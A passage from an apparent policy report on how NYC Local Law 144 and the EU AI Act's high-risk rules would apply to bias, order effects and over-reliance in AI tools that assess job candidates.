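A separate federal change could affect the city more directly, because Local Law 144 takes its racial and gender groups from the EEO-1, a yearly federal report on employees' race and sex. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing this report, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to do so (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The city may have to define the groups itself.

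### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, treats many systems that assess people as high-risk. These include systems used in education and, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, in recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. The Act therefore covers more kinds of assessment than Local Law 144, but its duties for these systems do not yet apply. An amendment in July postponed them from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date.

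From then on, providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) will have to look for certain biases and correct them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, describes these as biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. That clearly covers marking a candidate down for having a woman's name. It probably does not cover a preference for the first CV or for GPT-4o's wording, unless the preference puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Marking candidates down for non-native English, for example, might disadvantage people of certain ethnic origins.

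The Act also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust. A regulator could argue that a judge fails this standard if its choice changes when two files swap places, but the requirement doesn't mention order effects or specify how to test for them. The Act's provisions on human oversight do mention people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which Wilson and colleagues measured.

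The July amendment lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of these systems already had this permission, and the same safeguards apply. An employer could therefore audit its own results by ethnic group without relying on the vendor's figures.

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers will also have to keep monitoring their systems after selling them, and the Commission must publish guidance on this by 2 September 2027. The Commission could reasonably use that guidance to ask providers to repeat tests for the effects of order, length and wording after each update.
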